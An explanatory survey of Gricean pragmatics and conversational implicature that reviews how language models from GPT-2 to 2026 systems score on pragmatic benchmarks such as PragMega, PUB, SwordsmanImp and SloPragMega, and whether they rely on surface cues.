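# Non-conventional inference in language models: where fine-grained pragmatic tests show failures

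## Conventional and non-conventional inference

Pragmatics is the study of what speakers mean, as distinct from what their sentences mean. The two often differ. Someone who answers a dinner invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow" has turned it down, although nothing in English grammar or vocabulary links exams with refusing dinner. Korde and Resnik, in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, cite a count in which 27% of question-and-answer exchanges contained indirect answers of this sort. Listeners make these inferences so easily that they rarely notice them. Researchers have spent several years studying whether language models can make them too, and they disagree about which kinds the models can handle. The terms they use come mostly from the philosophy of language.

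### Grice's account of conversation

Much of it goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a joint activity, like mending a car: a mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. His cooperative principle is the matching expectation about speech, that at each point speakers will contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires. Under it he grouped more specific rules, the maxims, in four categories:

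- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers often break these maxims, but Grice's theory still applies because hearers assume that the speaker is cooperating at some level and work out what the speaker must believe for that to be true. What they infer this way is a conversational implicature, something the speaker conveys without saying it.

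A favourite example in research on language models comes from Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. One person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves." The reply means no. On Grice's general pattern, the questioner could get there as follows:

1. The speaker has said only that they wore gloves, which is not literally an answer to a question about fingerprints.
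2. Nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped cooperating, so the reply ought to bear on the question.
3. Gloves cover the fingertips, and it is bare fingertips that leave prints. The reply bears on the question if the speaker believes that they left none.
4. The speaker knows that the questioner can see this, and has done nothing to head the conclusion off.
5. So the speaker means the questioner to conclude that there are no fingerprints.

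The words contribute only the literal meaning of "I wore gloves" to this argument. The question, the facts about fingertips and the assumption that both people know those facts come from outside the words. If the question had been "Were you careful with the manuscript?", the same answer would have implied yes. Hearers can grasp the implication intuitively, without consciously going through the steps. Grice required only that such an argument could replace the intuition.

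The person who wore gloves has broken no maxim, or none that matters once the connection is clear. Other implicatures come from flouting, in which the speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer can rule out both a slip and an attempt to deceive, and therefore looks for another meaning. Grice's best-known case is a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The writer taught the candidate and knows that the reader wants more, so the most likely reason for saying so little is that the writer thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy and would rather not put that on paper.

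A speaker can also fall short of a maxim without flouting it. They may opt out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed", or break the maxim quietly, which misleads the listener. Two maxims may also clash. When someone planning a visit asks where a friend lives, a speaker may answer "somewhere in the South of France". The answer gives too little information because giving more would mean guessing, so it conveys that the speaker does not know the town.

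### Meanings that travel with a word

Grice called implicatures like the one about gloves particularised, meaning that they arise only in a specific situation. He contrasted them with generalised implicatures, which a form of words carries unless something blocks them. His example was "X is meeting a woman this evening", from which hearers gather that the woman is not X's wife, sister or mother.

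Later work has concentrated on scalar implicatures, a generalised kind that arises when a speaker uses a weaker word where a stronger one exists, such as "some" instead of "all", "or" instead of "and", or "possible" instead of "certain". The hearer assumes that a cooperative speaker would have used the stronger word if it were true, and concludes that it does not apply. Levinson (2000), in *Presumptive Meanings*, showed both kinds of implicature in one sentence, "Some of the guests are already leaving." In reply to "What time is it?" it suggests that the hour is late, and in reply to "Where's John?" it suggests that John may have gone. In both cases it also implies that not all of the guests are leaving.

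The literal meaning of "some" is compatible with "all", so a speaker can take back the suggestion of "not all" without contradiction, as in "some passed, in fact all did". Linguists call this cancellation. It also works for particularised implicatures, as in "I have to work, but I might be able to leave early."

The contrast is less clean than Levinson's sentence suggests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, someone asks "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" and hears "Some athletes smoke." The speaker conveys ignorance about the rest, not that some athletes don't smoke. Critics of Grice raise a deeper difficulty. "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger than "some athletes smoke", yet hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". Grice's reasoning applies equally to "all" and "several", so it cannot fully explain how hearers reach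 "not all". They seem to know beforehand that "some" contrasts with "all" in a way it doesn't with "several". If so, even the textbook inference from "some" to "not all" rests partly on convention.

Custom in this sense is not what Grice meant by "conventional implicature", and the two are easy to confuse. He kept that term for something that the meaning of a word adds to what the speaker says. His example was "therefore"; another is "but". A speaker who calls someone "rich but honest" indicates a contrast between wealth and honesty, and cannot smoothly withdraw it by adding that there is none. "Some" does not behave like that. Conventional inference, the notion at issue in studies of language models, is an inference that hangs on a familiar word or set phrase, and it covers generalised implicatures and stock indirect requests. Non-conventional inference is what the listener must build from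 the situation and the speaker's aims because the wording does not settle it. (Grice's usage is different here as well: he counted every conversational implicature as nonconventional.)

### How a request becomes a set phrase

"Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability. The philosopher John Searle explained in 1975 how it can serve as a request, starting from the conditions any request must meet. In the version given in a University of Mosul handout (2025), the hearer must be able to do the act, the speaker must want the hearer to do it, the sentence must be about a future act of the hearer, and the utterance must count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. "Can you pass the salt?" is about the first condition. At a dinner table the answer is obvious, so the hearer looks for another act to which ability matters, here a request. In the summary of Searle's paper in a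 bibliography from the publisher John Benjamins, the request is the primary act, and the question is the secondary act through which the speaker performs it.

Diners do not appear to reason like this each time. In *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, Morgan (1978) attributed this to the difference between conventions of language, which fix what a sentence literally means, and conventions of usage, which fix what people customarily do with it. "Can you pass the salt?" keeps its literal meaning, but it has become a customary way to make a request, so hearers no longer work out the request from that meaning.

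One sign that an inference has become conventional is that it depends more on the exact wording. Grice expected conversational implicatures to be nondetachable, meaning that they survive rewording, because the hearer derives them from what the speaker says and not from how the speaker puts it. "I had gloves on the whole time" implies the same thing as "I wore gloves." But "Do you have the ability to pass the salt?" asks almost the same question as "Can you pass the salt?" and sounds like an odd question about the hearer's physical ability. The stock form can still be meant literally, since a physiotherapist who asks "Can you lift your elbow?" may want to know whether the patient is able to.

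### Sarcasm, deflection and silence

The intended meaning of other utterances depends almost entirely on the situation. In sarcasm, or irony, a speaker says something whose literal content they plainly do not endorse, usually to criticise. In Grice's example, a man whose close friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story. They see that he cannot believe it and take him to mean the opposite. But hearers cannot always rely on a remark being obviously false. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a lorry driver in a blizzard tells a dispatcher in sunny Denver that the weather is lovely, and the dispatcher may have no independent knowledge of the weather on the pass. A patently false remark could also be a metaphor, so the hearer can tell from its falsity that the speaker means something else, but not what.

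Deflection is replying in a way that avoids the question or remark, for instance by changing the subject. In Grice's example, a guest at a genteel tea party calls an absent woman an old bag. After an appalled pause, another guest says that the weather has been delightful this summer. This remark would be small talk at a bus stop, but here the second guest uses it to convey that the insult is not a fit topic, and perhaps that the first guest has committed a gaffe.

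People can also convey meaning through silence. Suppose a playwright asks a friend what she thought of the play's first night, and the friend says nothing and reaches for her coat. Grice defined implicature through what a speaker says, so this case falls outside his term, but the encyclopedia entry treats it as closely similar. The playwright must make much the same kind of inference, using only her question, the praise she might have expected and what she knows of her friend.

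Fixed and situation-dependent meanings are the ends of a scale. Bultinck, in a review of *Presumptive Meanings*, argues that meanings are more or less conventional and more or less independent of context, with no sharp division into two kinds. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even among scalar words, the rate at which people draw the inference varies widely from one pair to another. "I have to work", in reply to an invitation, is particularised by Grice's criterion, but it is such a common excuse that a listener may recognise it almost as a formula. Among sarcastic remarks, "thanks a lot" is much closer to being a set phrase than "the weather's lovely". A test score for "sarcasm" or "indirect answers" therefore depends a good deal on which examples the testers chose.

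### Two accounts of the listener

Theorists also disagree about how listeners process implicatures, and the disagreement matters most for "some". On Levinson's account, hearers presume generalised implicatures automatically and withdraw them when the context conflicts with them. He argues that articulating speech takes about four times as long as the mental work of planning or understanding it, so speakers can save time by leaving unsaid what hearers will presume. A hearer told "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" will presume that there is no cone on the cube as well and that the pyramid touches the cube. Levinson left particularised implicatures to a separate theory.

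In *Relevance* (1995, first published in 1986), Sperber and Wilson give generalised implicatures no such special status. They hold that the human mind seeks the greatest gain in understanding for the least effort, and that anyone who speaks to another person implies that the utterance is worth attending to. On their account, hearers look for an interpretation that makes the utterance worth their attention, and they reach every implicature by the same kind of inference, which takes some effort.

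An example from Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, shows the consequence for "some". Henry has agreed to fetch the dessert as soon as the guests begin to arrive. The bell rings and Jane calls out "Some of the guests have arrived." Henry sets off for the patisserie and need not consider whether all of them have come. If he had just asked Jane whether everyone was there, he would have inferred from the same sentence that some were missing. Noveck and Sperber also question whether defaults save effort. If hearers had to cancel a default a third of the time, they would spend effort deriving it every time and more effort cancelling it.

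Experiments with people give some support to the effort account but do not settle the matter. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals", because they read "some" as "some but not all", respond more slowly, and they reject it less often under time pressure or when they have to hold other information in memory. Kou and colleagues review this work and note that other experimenters dispute it. Katsos and Cummins think the evidence counts against strong defaults, but point out that it does not show that "some" and "I wore gloves" depend on the same mechanism.

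Kou and colleagues derive competing predictions from the two accounts for models that write out reasoning before they answer. If enrichment requires effort, and written reasoning supplies it, more reasoning should produce more "not all" readings. If "not all" is a default, a model that uses its reasoning to check strict logic may cancel it, while performance on implicatures that depend on the situation should hold steady or improve. Neither prediction follows from the human theory alone, because generated text may not resemble a listener's effort in the relevant way.

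### The claim and how to test it

This section examines the claim that language models handle conventional inference well but fail at non-conventional inference because they rely on surface cues. A surface cue is a feature of the text that correlates with the right answer without being the reason for it, such as a single word, a familiar phrase or a mismatch in tone. If most stories in a test that pair gushing praise with a disaster are sarcastic, a model can score well by spotting the mismatch, without working out what the speaker is trying to do. Ruis and colleagues checked their own test for such cues.

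A gap in scores between the two kinds of inference would support only the first half of the claim. Situation-dependent examples may instead be harder because they require more knowledge of the world and people disagree about them more often. To show that cues cause the gap, an experimenter has to vary the cues independently of the meaning.

One way to test whether a model infers what the speaker means is to change the situation and keep the words. If "I wore gloves" answers the question about the manuscript instead, a model that works out the speaker's meaning should switch from "no" to "yes", whereas a model that has only learned to pair gloves with "no" will still answer "no". A second test keeps the situation and changes incidental details, for example by replacing the gloves with "my hands were never bare" or removing the exclamation mark from a sarcastic compliment. By Grice's nondetachability,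 the implicature should survive the new wording, so the answer should stay the same. Either result is weak without the other, because a model that always answers "no" will pass every rewording test, and a model that reacts to any unfamiliar word in the question can look sensitive to the situation. Passing both tests on the same examples is persuasive evidence of inference.

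## Multiple-choice tests with labelled wrong answers

A test that records only right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. One model may interpret a remark literally, another may pick the option that repeats the most words from the story, and another may recognise that the speaker means something else but choose the wrong meaning. A test writer can separate these mistakes by writing each wrong option to match one of them and labelling it accordingly. Over many items, the labels on a model's wrong choices give some idea of how it chooses its answers.

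### The latte question

Psychologists wrote a large set of such questions, called PragMega, to study people. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave seven of its tasks to language models. In one item, Leslie and Jane are chatting in a coffee shop. Leslie asks about a man she saw Jane with the night before, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The test asks why Jane responded like this and offers four labelled answers:

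- Correct: Jane does not want to discuss the subject that Leslie has raised.
- Literal: she thinks the latte is the best in town.
- Associative distractor: the man Leslie saw makes unbelievable lattes.
- Non-literal distractor: a coffee break is not a good time to discuss men.

Jane is deflecting, much like Grice's tea-party guest who starts talking about the weather. The literal answer is tempting because it may well be true, since she can like the latte and still be dodging the question, but it does not explain why she brought the latte up. The associative answer reuses more of the dialogue than any other option, so a model that matches words should fall for it. The correct answer shares hardly anything with the dialogue apart from Leslie's name. A model that picks the answer about coffee breaks has registered that Jane is avoiding the question and got her reason wrong. (Some other tests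 have the character say nothing at all, which leaves no remark to take literally.)

Other items are easier to answer from surface cues. In a sample irony item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The wrong answers are that he enjoys listening to the fighting, that the air conditioning is keeping them cool, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday. None of these is a mistaken ironic reading, so a model that only notices the clash between "fighting" and "pleasant" and reverses the remark will get the item right. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model has worked out what the father means, though choosing the air conditioning would be good evidence that it relies on loose association.

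### What the models of 2022 chose

Each of the seven tasks has 20 to 40 items. Five of them give a short story, a remark and a question, and cover white lies, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor. In the humour task the model chooses the punchline that makes a joke funny, and in the coherence task it decides whether two sentences make a sensible story. Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people who had answered nearly identical questions. The models, all now obsolete, were GPT-2, two sizes each of the open models Tk-Instruct and Flan-T5, and OpenAI's text-ada-001 and text-davinci-002.

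Hu and colleagues gave each model the instructions, the story and the numbered options, ending with the word "Answer:". They then measured the probability the model gave to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next token, rather than having it write out an answer. They counted an item as correct if the number of the correct option had the highest probability. Because a model may favour certain numbers regardless of the options' content, they ran every item with the options in five random orders. This method also gives a probability for each wrong option, so it shows which mistake a model is most likely to make, even on items it gets right.

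GPT-2, text-ada-001 and the smaller Flan-T5 did no better than chance. Accuracy jumped once models passed a billion parameters, but training also mattered, since the larger Flan-T5 beat a Tk-Instruct model of the same size. The largest models beat chance on almost every task and came close to human accuracy on some. They did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the intended punchline 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Hu and colleagues observe that all three tasks involve someone violating listeners' expectations, and suggest that models may lack some of the social expectations that people bring to a conversation.

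People mostly chose the correct option, sometimes the literal one and rarely a distractor. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern with more literal choices. Two middling models, Tk-Instruct with 3 billion parameters and the smaller Flan-T5, preferred the literal answer. There were exceptions among the better models. In one metaphor item, a character calls investors squirrels collecting nuts. The literal wrong answer is that the company hired squirrels, and a half-figurative one is that the investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do. On metaphor items, text-davinci-002 and the larger Flan-T5 preferred half-figurative wrong answers to literal ones. On jokes, text-davinci-002 preferred the slapstick ending to the endings that were not funny.

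Hu and colleagues built the distractors from word overlap and association, and the better models mostly avoided them, which is evidence against the crudest version of the surface-cue explanation. Their typical mistake was to choose the sentence's literal meaning. This is still a failure of non-conventional inference, but a different one from being misled by a word. To explain the correct answers, Hu and colleagues suggest that the models may infer intentions from low-level regularities in language, or may have learned a rough representation of other minds as a by-product of predicting text. They say that their experiments cannot decide between the two.

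They also considered which cues text might supply for each task. Stories often describe someone closing a window after a character says it is cold, so a model could learn to link the remark with the action. Irony often comes with a mismatch in sentiment. An odd length or a sudden change of topic can signal a flouted maxim, but recognising the oddity does not tell a model what the speaker meant. Irony and flouted maxims were still among the hardest tasks, so if the models used such cues, they gained little from them.

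### Removing the story and scrambling it

In the first of two follow-up experiments that changed the input, Hu and colleagues deleted the stories and kept the remark, the question and the options. They ran this version on the three best models and on 30 new people. One item then contains only Dan's remark, "The dog knocked it over", the question of why he responded that way, and the options. In the full story, Dan himself has brushed against his mother's vase, and without the story nobody could know that he is lying.

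Without the story, accuracy fell most for irony, followed by white lies and flouted maxims, and least for indirect requests and metaphor, the same pattern people showed. So the models were using the story on the tasks where people need it, and had not attached a fixed reading to each remark. But they may have used it only for surface cues. The car story contains the word "fighting", so removing the story would hurt a model that relies on clashes in tone just as much as one that infers how the father feels.

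Hu and colleagues take the small drop for indirect requests as a sign that some of them, such as "I am getting cold", have become conventional. But not every item in the task is a stock phrase. In one item, a wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" Without the rubbish, she would just be asking about his plans. The average for "indirect requests" therefore mixes conventional requests with ones that depend wholly on the scene.

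In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the story, or all its words, and left the question and options intact. The three models still scored reasonably well on most tasks, but not on metaphor. They connect this with earlier findings that models often rely on individual words without combining them as people do.

Of the study's results, this one most favours the surface-cue explanation, since a jumbled story keeps its vocabulary but not its plot. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a careful reader could probably reconstruct what Dan did from "vase", "brushes", "breaks", "mother" and "dog", plus four well-formed answers. Hu and colleagues expected scrambling to hurt people too, but they did not test it. The exception for metaphor also makes sense, because the shuffling broke up the remark itself. A metaphor depends on which thing the speaker compares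 to which, whereas a lie about a vase can still be recognised without the word order.

For indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor, the larger models also gave more probability to the correct answer on the items that more people got right. Some stories state a character's feelings outright, for example that Sarah becomes angry, which could help both people and models. The correlation shows that people and models do well on similar items, but it would appear whether they used the same cues or made the same inferences.

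Neither experiment tested whether the answer changes when the same remark appears in a different situation. Newer benchmarks such as *DRInQ* (2026) vary the context in a controlled way.

### Sarcasm where there is none

The lean toward literal readings is not universal. Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *PUB*, compiled 14 multiple-choice tasks with about 28,000 questions on implicature, presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted) and words whose reference depends on the situation, such as "here" and "you". They tested versions of Llama 2, T5, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier.

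Two of the tasks use the same collection of figurative sentences. In the agreement task, one speaker says something figurative and the other agrees or disagrees, and the model has to tell which. In the sarcasm task, one speaker makes a plain statement, and the other says yes and adds a figure of speech that is either sincere or sarcastic. Among models with more than 13 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 13 points lower on sarcasm than on agreement, while people did about equally well on both.

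According to Sravanthi and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model often confused figurative agreement with sarcasm, while it identified real sarcasm correctly. In one example, a speaker calls a book a quick, entertaining read, and the other says that this is true and that reading it is a fun little jog. The model called this sarcastic disagreement. A model with a literal bias would make the opposite mistake and take every "yes" as agreement. Llama 2 seems to have relied on a surface cue, treating figurative wording after a "yes" as a sign of sarcasm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human judges' answers on the sarcasm task agreed with the answer key at 0.94 and with the model's answers at 0.34.

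Another experiment in *PUB* changed a cue directly. The model had to choose the right meaning of a figurative sentence, sometimes with a hint. The hint explained either why the right meaning was right, and so shared many words with it, or why the wrong meaning was wrong. Both kinds help anyone who follows the explanation, and people's scores differed by about one point between conditions. The models' accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when the hint discussed the wrong meaning. For example, one sentence says that a former slave tasted freedom shortly before she died. Given a hint that contrasted tasting something with dying before getting it, the model chose the answer in which she died without her freedom. This is the clearest demonstration from this period that overlapping words could lead models away from a meaning that people found easily. However, the task tests only the understanding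 of figures of speech, which is one part of non-conventional inference.

Sravanthi and colleagues also argue that missing knowledge of the world does not explain the models' failures, because the models did no better on the task with words like "here" and "you", which needs no such knowledge. The argument is weak, since the tasks differ in many other ways. The answer keys are also a problem. On the task of judging whether an assumption behind a dialogue is valid, the judges' agreement with the key was only 0.35, so a model's low score there may be due as much to the key as to the model.

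### Sitcom dialogue and the four maxims

PragMega stories are at most three sentences long. To get longer exchanges, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, built the SwordsmanImp dataset from 200 dialogues in *My Own Swordsman*, a Chinese sitcom about the staff of an inn in the Ming dynasty. The dialogues average nearly seven turns, and each contains one line with an implied meaning. The options are the implied meaning, a literal reading and two distractors that draw on the context. In one scene, a young woman named Wei lets slip that she has sneaked out of her home in the capital. When someone notices, she claims she meant that she skated out, since the Chinese word can mean either. In the literal option, she ice-skated out of the capital. The intended answer is that she is covering up her slip.

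In November 2023, GPT-4 chose the intended reading in 94% of the dialogues. Ten native speakers scored 93.1% on a sample of 32, which is not significantly different. The next best model, CausalLM with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.5%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55%. Text-davinci-002 scored 24%, just under the 25% expected from guessing, although it had scored over 60% on the English stories. Yue and colleagues attribute this drop to the longer and more complex dialogues, but the language also changed, and the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in their data. The share of literal answers fell with each generation of GPT models and was very low for GPT-4. Two models with 13 billion parameters chose distractors unusually often, perhaps because of irrelevant details in the dialogue.

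Choosing a reading was easier than producing one. Yue and colleagues asked five of the models to explain the hidden meaning in 32 dialogues, and 15 linguistics students rated the explanations. For reasonableness, GPT-4 scored 4.24, GPT-3.5-Turbo 3.17 and CausalLM only 2.33, although CausalLM had beaten GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 20 points on the multiple-choice version. Seeing four good options evidently helps a model find the right reading. Even GPT-4 sometimes missed the point. In one dialogue, an exasperated sister asks her boasting, drunken brother whether he can't drink a thousand ounces in one gulp, and GPT-4 interpreted this as questioning his capacity.

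The researchers also recorded which of Grice's maxims each line breaks. Neither models nor people were consistently weak on any one maxim, and GPT-4 scored above 90% on all four. This may be partly because many of the lines break more than one maxim, which would make differences between maxims harder to detect.

Other tests do show differences, but not the same ones. In a Korean test from 2024, described in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), models did badly on the maxim of relation and well on quality when they chose from options, and the pattern reversed when they answered open questions. The models were also biased towards literal meanings. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) presents SloPragEval, a Slovene adaptation of a set of 300 items on the maxims. One fifth of the items are plain literal remarks, which show whether a model finds hidden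 meanings everywhere. Volunteers, at least six per item, averaged about 85%, and GPT-5 scored 81% with Slovene instructions.

In the Slovene test, people found manner the hardest maxim, and both they and GPT-5 got about 67% of these items right. When people score that low, either the obscure remarks are ambiguous or the answer key is debatable. The widest gap between people and models was on quantity, where a speaker says too little or too much. People got over 80% right, GPT-5 got 66%, and its chat version got 76%. These items resemble Grice's reference letter, in which the meaning lies in what the writer has left out. They may contain no odd word or clash of tone to react to, so the surface-cue explanation would predict this gap. But the result is based on roughly 48 items, and the sitcom dialogues show no similar gap.

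### Scores since 2025

Several groups have rerun the PragMega items on newer models. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, March 2025) tested six models on the five tasks that depend on a speaker's remark. When GPT-4o answered without written reasoning, it did very well on white lies but got 69% on irony. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, November 2026) reports the most recent run, which tested eight models on all seven tasks with the models' own thinking switched off or kept to a minimum. It also includes new items in the same style, using scenes from the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, for the three tasks that Hu and colleagues had found hardest.

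The table gives accuracy in per cent when models answer directly in English. The figures for GPT-4o come from Sato and colleagues and the others from Cao and colleagues.

| Task | GPT-4o, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | Gemini-3.5-Flash, 2026 | Gemini-3.5-Flash, sitcom scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | 97 | 93 | 100 | not tested |
| Indirect requests | 93 | 93 | 97 | not tested |
| Metaphor | 88 | 90 | 98 | not tested |
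| Irony | 69 | 80 | 97 | 95 |
| Flouted maxims | 76 | 85 | 98 | 87 |
| Humour | not tested | 93 | 100 | 78 |
| Coherence | not tested | 81 | 92 | not tested |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, a Google model and the best in the run, misses no more than about one item in twenty on six of the seven tasks: white lies, indirect requests, metaphor, irony, flouted maxims and humour. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training raised the open model Qwen3-14B from 81.7% to 85.8% on PragMega, within one point of the human estimate, so the average person must score around 86%. On irony, Sato and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored below people at 86% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and matched them at 92% when the prompt included a summary of Grice's theory. Gemini scores 97% on irony. It is therefore at or above human level on all six tasks. Its 92% on coherence is harder to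 compare with human performance, but that task doesn't involve a speaker's hidden meaning.

SloPragMega, a Slovene adaptation of three PragMega tasks, supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 got every metaphor and every joke right, and 96% of the irony items. Brglez and Vintar warn that models may have seen the English originals in training or may be working through English. That can't fully explain the joke results, because they had to rewrite some of the jokes completely. For example, they replaced an English joke about a French mime who "went quietly" with one about two clowns who left "without a circus", a Slovene idiom for leaving without a fuss. But most items stay closer to their sources, and no one has measured how people do on this version.

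The sitcom scenes guard better against memorisation because Cao and colleagues wrote new options, replaced the characters' names and condensed the plots. On these scenes, Gemini-3.5-Flash fell to 87% on flouted maxims and 78% on jokes but stayed at 95% on irony. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 65% on maxims and 62% on jokes. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, dropped below 50% on all three tasks. Near-perfect scores on PragMega's three-sentence stories therefore don't carry over to messier talk. The fall doesn't show that the models had memorised those stories, since the sitcom scenes are longer and may contain harder jokes. A larger share of the models' errors than of native speakers' errors were literal readings, though only ten speakers of each language took part.

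Hu and colleagues' ranking of the tasks still holds for the weaker models. Averaged over all eight models in the 2026 run, humour (61%), irony (66%) and flouted maxims (68%) are still the lowest PragMega scores, and indirect requests (87%) the highest. These scores seem to fit the split between conventional and non-conventional inference, but white lies do not. The story-removal experiment showed that white lies depend on the story almost as much as irony does, and they contain no stock phrase to signal them. Yet models average 83% on them, and GPT-4o scored higher on white lies than on any other task. Dependence on the situation therefore can't by itself be what makes irony hard.

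Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the test. Sato and colleagues show an item that GPT-4o got wrong under every prompt they had compared up to that point. A teacher tells the principal about a new pupil who did poorly in her entrance exam and remarks, "This one is really sharp." The answer marked correct is that he means she is not very clever. But he could be defending her despite the bad result, and Sato and colleagues concede that the item seems difficult even for people and may need more context. In a task of 20 items, one such item changes accuracy by five percentage points.

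They also found that prompts can raise scores for reasons unconnected with the theory in them. GPT-4o scored 90.2% over the five tasks when asked to reason in line with Grice, without an explanation of his theory, and 90.0% when asked to follow a made-up "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory". It scored 94% with a full summary of Grice's theory, so the content helps somewhat, but part of the gain may come from prompting the model to look for a meaning beyond the words.

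### One ability or several

All of these tests group their items by linguistic category, such as irony or metaphor, but these categories may not match the skills a reader uses. The PragMega materials come from a study of this question, *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, in which Sammy Floyd, Olessia Jouravlev and colleagues gave 776 people 20 tasks that took about eight hours per person. The researchers looked at which tasks were correlated, meaning that people who did well on one also tended to do well on the other. If pragmatic skill were a single ability, all 20 tasks would be correlated even after accounting for differences in general intelligence.

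The abstract in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Interprets Sarcasm, Tone, and Hidden Meaning* reports three clusters of tasks among the first 376 participants. One covers social conventions, including indirect requests, conversational implicatures and irony. Another covers intonation, and the third covers inferences about causes that rest on knowledge of how the world works. The researchers then preregistered a replication with 400 new people, and the structure largely held. They named the clusters after seeing which tasks grouped together, so the labels are interpretations.

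Indirect requests and irony are in the same cluster, which is interesting for the claim about language models. Many indirect requests are close to set phrases, and irony depends heavily on the scene, so they would seem to call for different skills. In people they apparently don't, or not to a degree that this method detects. The two could still differ in difficulty, since everyone might find irony harder than requests while the same people remain the best at both. The result also doesn't show that models are built the same way. A comparable analysis of models would need scores from many of them and some way of separating pragmatic skill from general capability, and eight models of very different sizes are too few. The authors do suggest that the three components may be "variably challenging" for AI systems.

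None of the tests described here covers the intonation cluster, because they are all written. MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters* gives an example from the battery in which someone who says "I wanted blue and black socks", with the stress on "black", implies that the black ones were forgotten. Sarcasm also often relies on tone of voice, which a writer has to replace with a surface cue, such as an exaggerated word or a description of the speaker's mood.

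## Comparisons between word-triggered and situation-triggered implicatures

None of the seven PragMega tasks that researchers gave to models tests words that suggest an upper limit, such as "some" and "or". The scores therefore don't test the first half of the claim, that models are reliable when the wording triggers the inference. Testing it requires giving the same model both kinds of implicature in the same format, because scores from two separate benchmarks may differ for reasons unrelated to pragmatics.

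### Replies that mean yes or no

Ruis and colleagues made such a comparison with short exchanges like the one about gloves. Each of their 600 test items consists of a question and an indirect reply that means either yes or no. They wrote each item as two sentences that are identical except that one ends in "which means yes" and the other in "which means no". In one item, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday and Juan responds "I have to work". A model gets this item right if it gives the "no" sentence the higher probability. This test is lenient, because a model can pass without ever producing "no". Ruis and colleagues ran each item in six different wordings. They had no access to probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those two had to write out yes or no.

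Twenty people, with five answering each item, averaged 86.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, scored between 51% and 61% without worked examples. OpenAI's 2022 models, which were further trained to follow instructions, scored 71% to 72%. GPT-4, which Ruis and colleagues added in a 2023 revision, scored 81.8%, though all of these models are now obsolete.

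They then sorted the items by hand, but only 217 of the 600 clearly fit a type. The table gives accuracy in per cent for those types, with no worked examples in the prompt. BlenderBot is an older chatbot with about 3 billion parameters.

| Type | Example of a question and reply | Items | People | GPT-4, 2023 | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised | "You know all these people?" "Some." | 47 | 92 | 90 | 76 |
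| Particularised | "Want to stay for a nightcap?" "I've gotta get up early." | 94 | 83 | 72 | 45 |
| World knowledge | "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." | 23 | 93 | 92 | 48 |
| Idiom | "Would he fire me?" "He's all bark and no bite." | 42 | 93 | 91 | 61 |
| Rhetorical question | "Can you drive that far?" "Can fish swim?" | 11 | 93 | 85 | 64 |

GPT-4 scored within about two points of people on generalised items but nearly 12 points below them on particularised ones. People also did worse on particularised items, but by nine points, compared with 18 for GPT-4. Thirty worked examples did not close GPT-4's gap between the two types. Five examples with the reasoning written out raised its score on particularised items to 82%, close to the human score, and left it at 89% on generalised ones. So the claimed pattern existed in 2023, but most of it went away when the model reasoned in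 steps.

A model that leaned towards "no" would do well on the generalised items, because "some" and words like it usually deny something stronger, and "no" seems to be correct for about three quarters of these items. BlenderBot was near chance over the whole test, at 53%, but got 76% of the generalised items right, with the same score in all six wordings. T0, another small model of the period, got 24% of them right after seeing five examples, and 56% of the particularised ones. One would expect these scores if BlenderBot always gave the same answer, presumably "no", and T0 always gave the other. GPT-4's 90% on generalised items is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it beat the best constant answer by only 14 points, while people beat it by about 16. GPT-4 did fall short on particularised items, where it beat the best constant answer by 16 points and people beat it by about 27.

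The comparison also depends on how the examples are sorted. "I wore gloves" is a standard case of a particularised implicature, but Ruis and colleagues classed it as world knowledge, a category in which GPT-4 matched people. Pooling the 23 world-knowledge items with the particularised ones would put GPT-4 at about 76% and people at about 85%, which narrows the difference a little.

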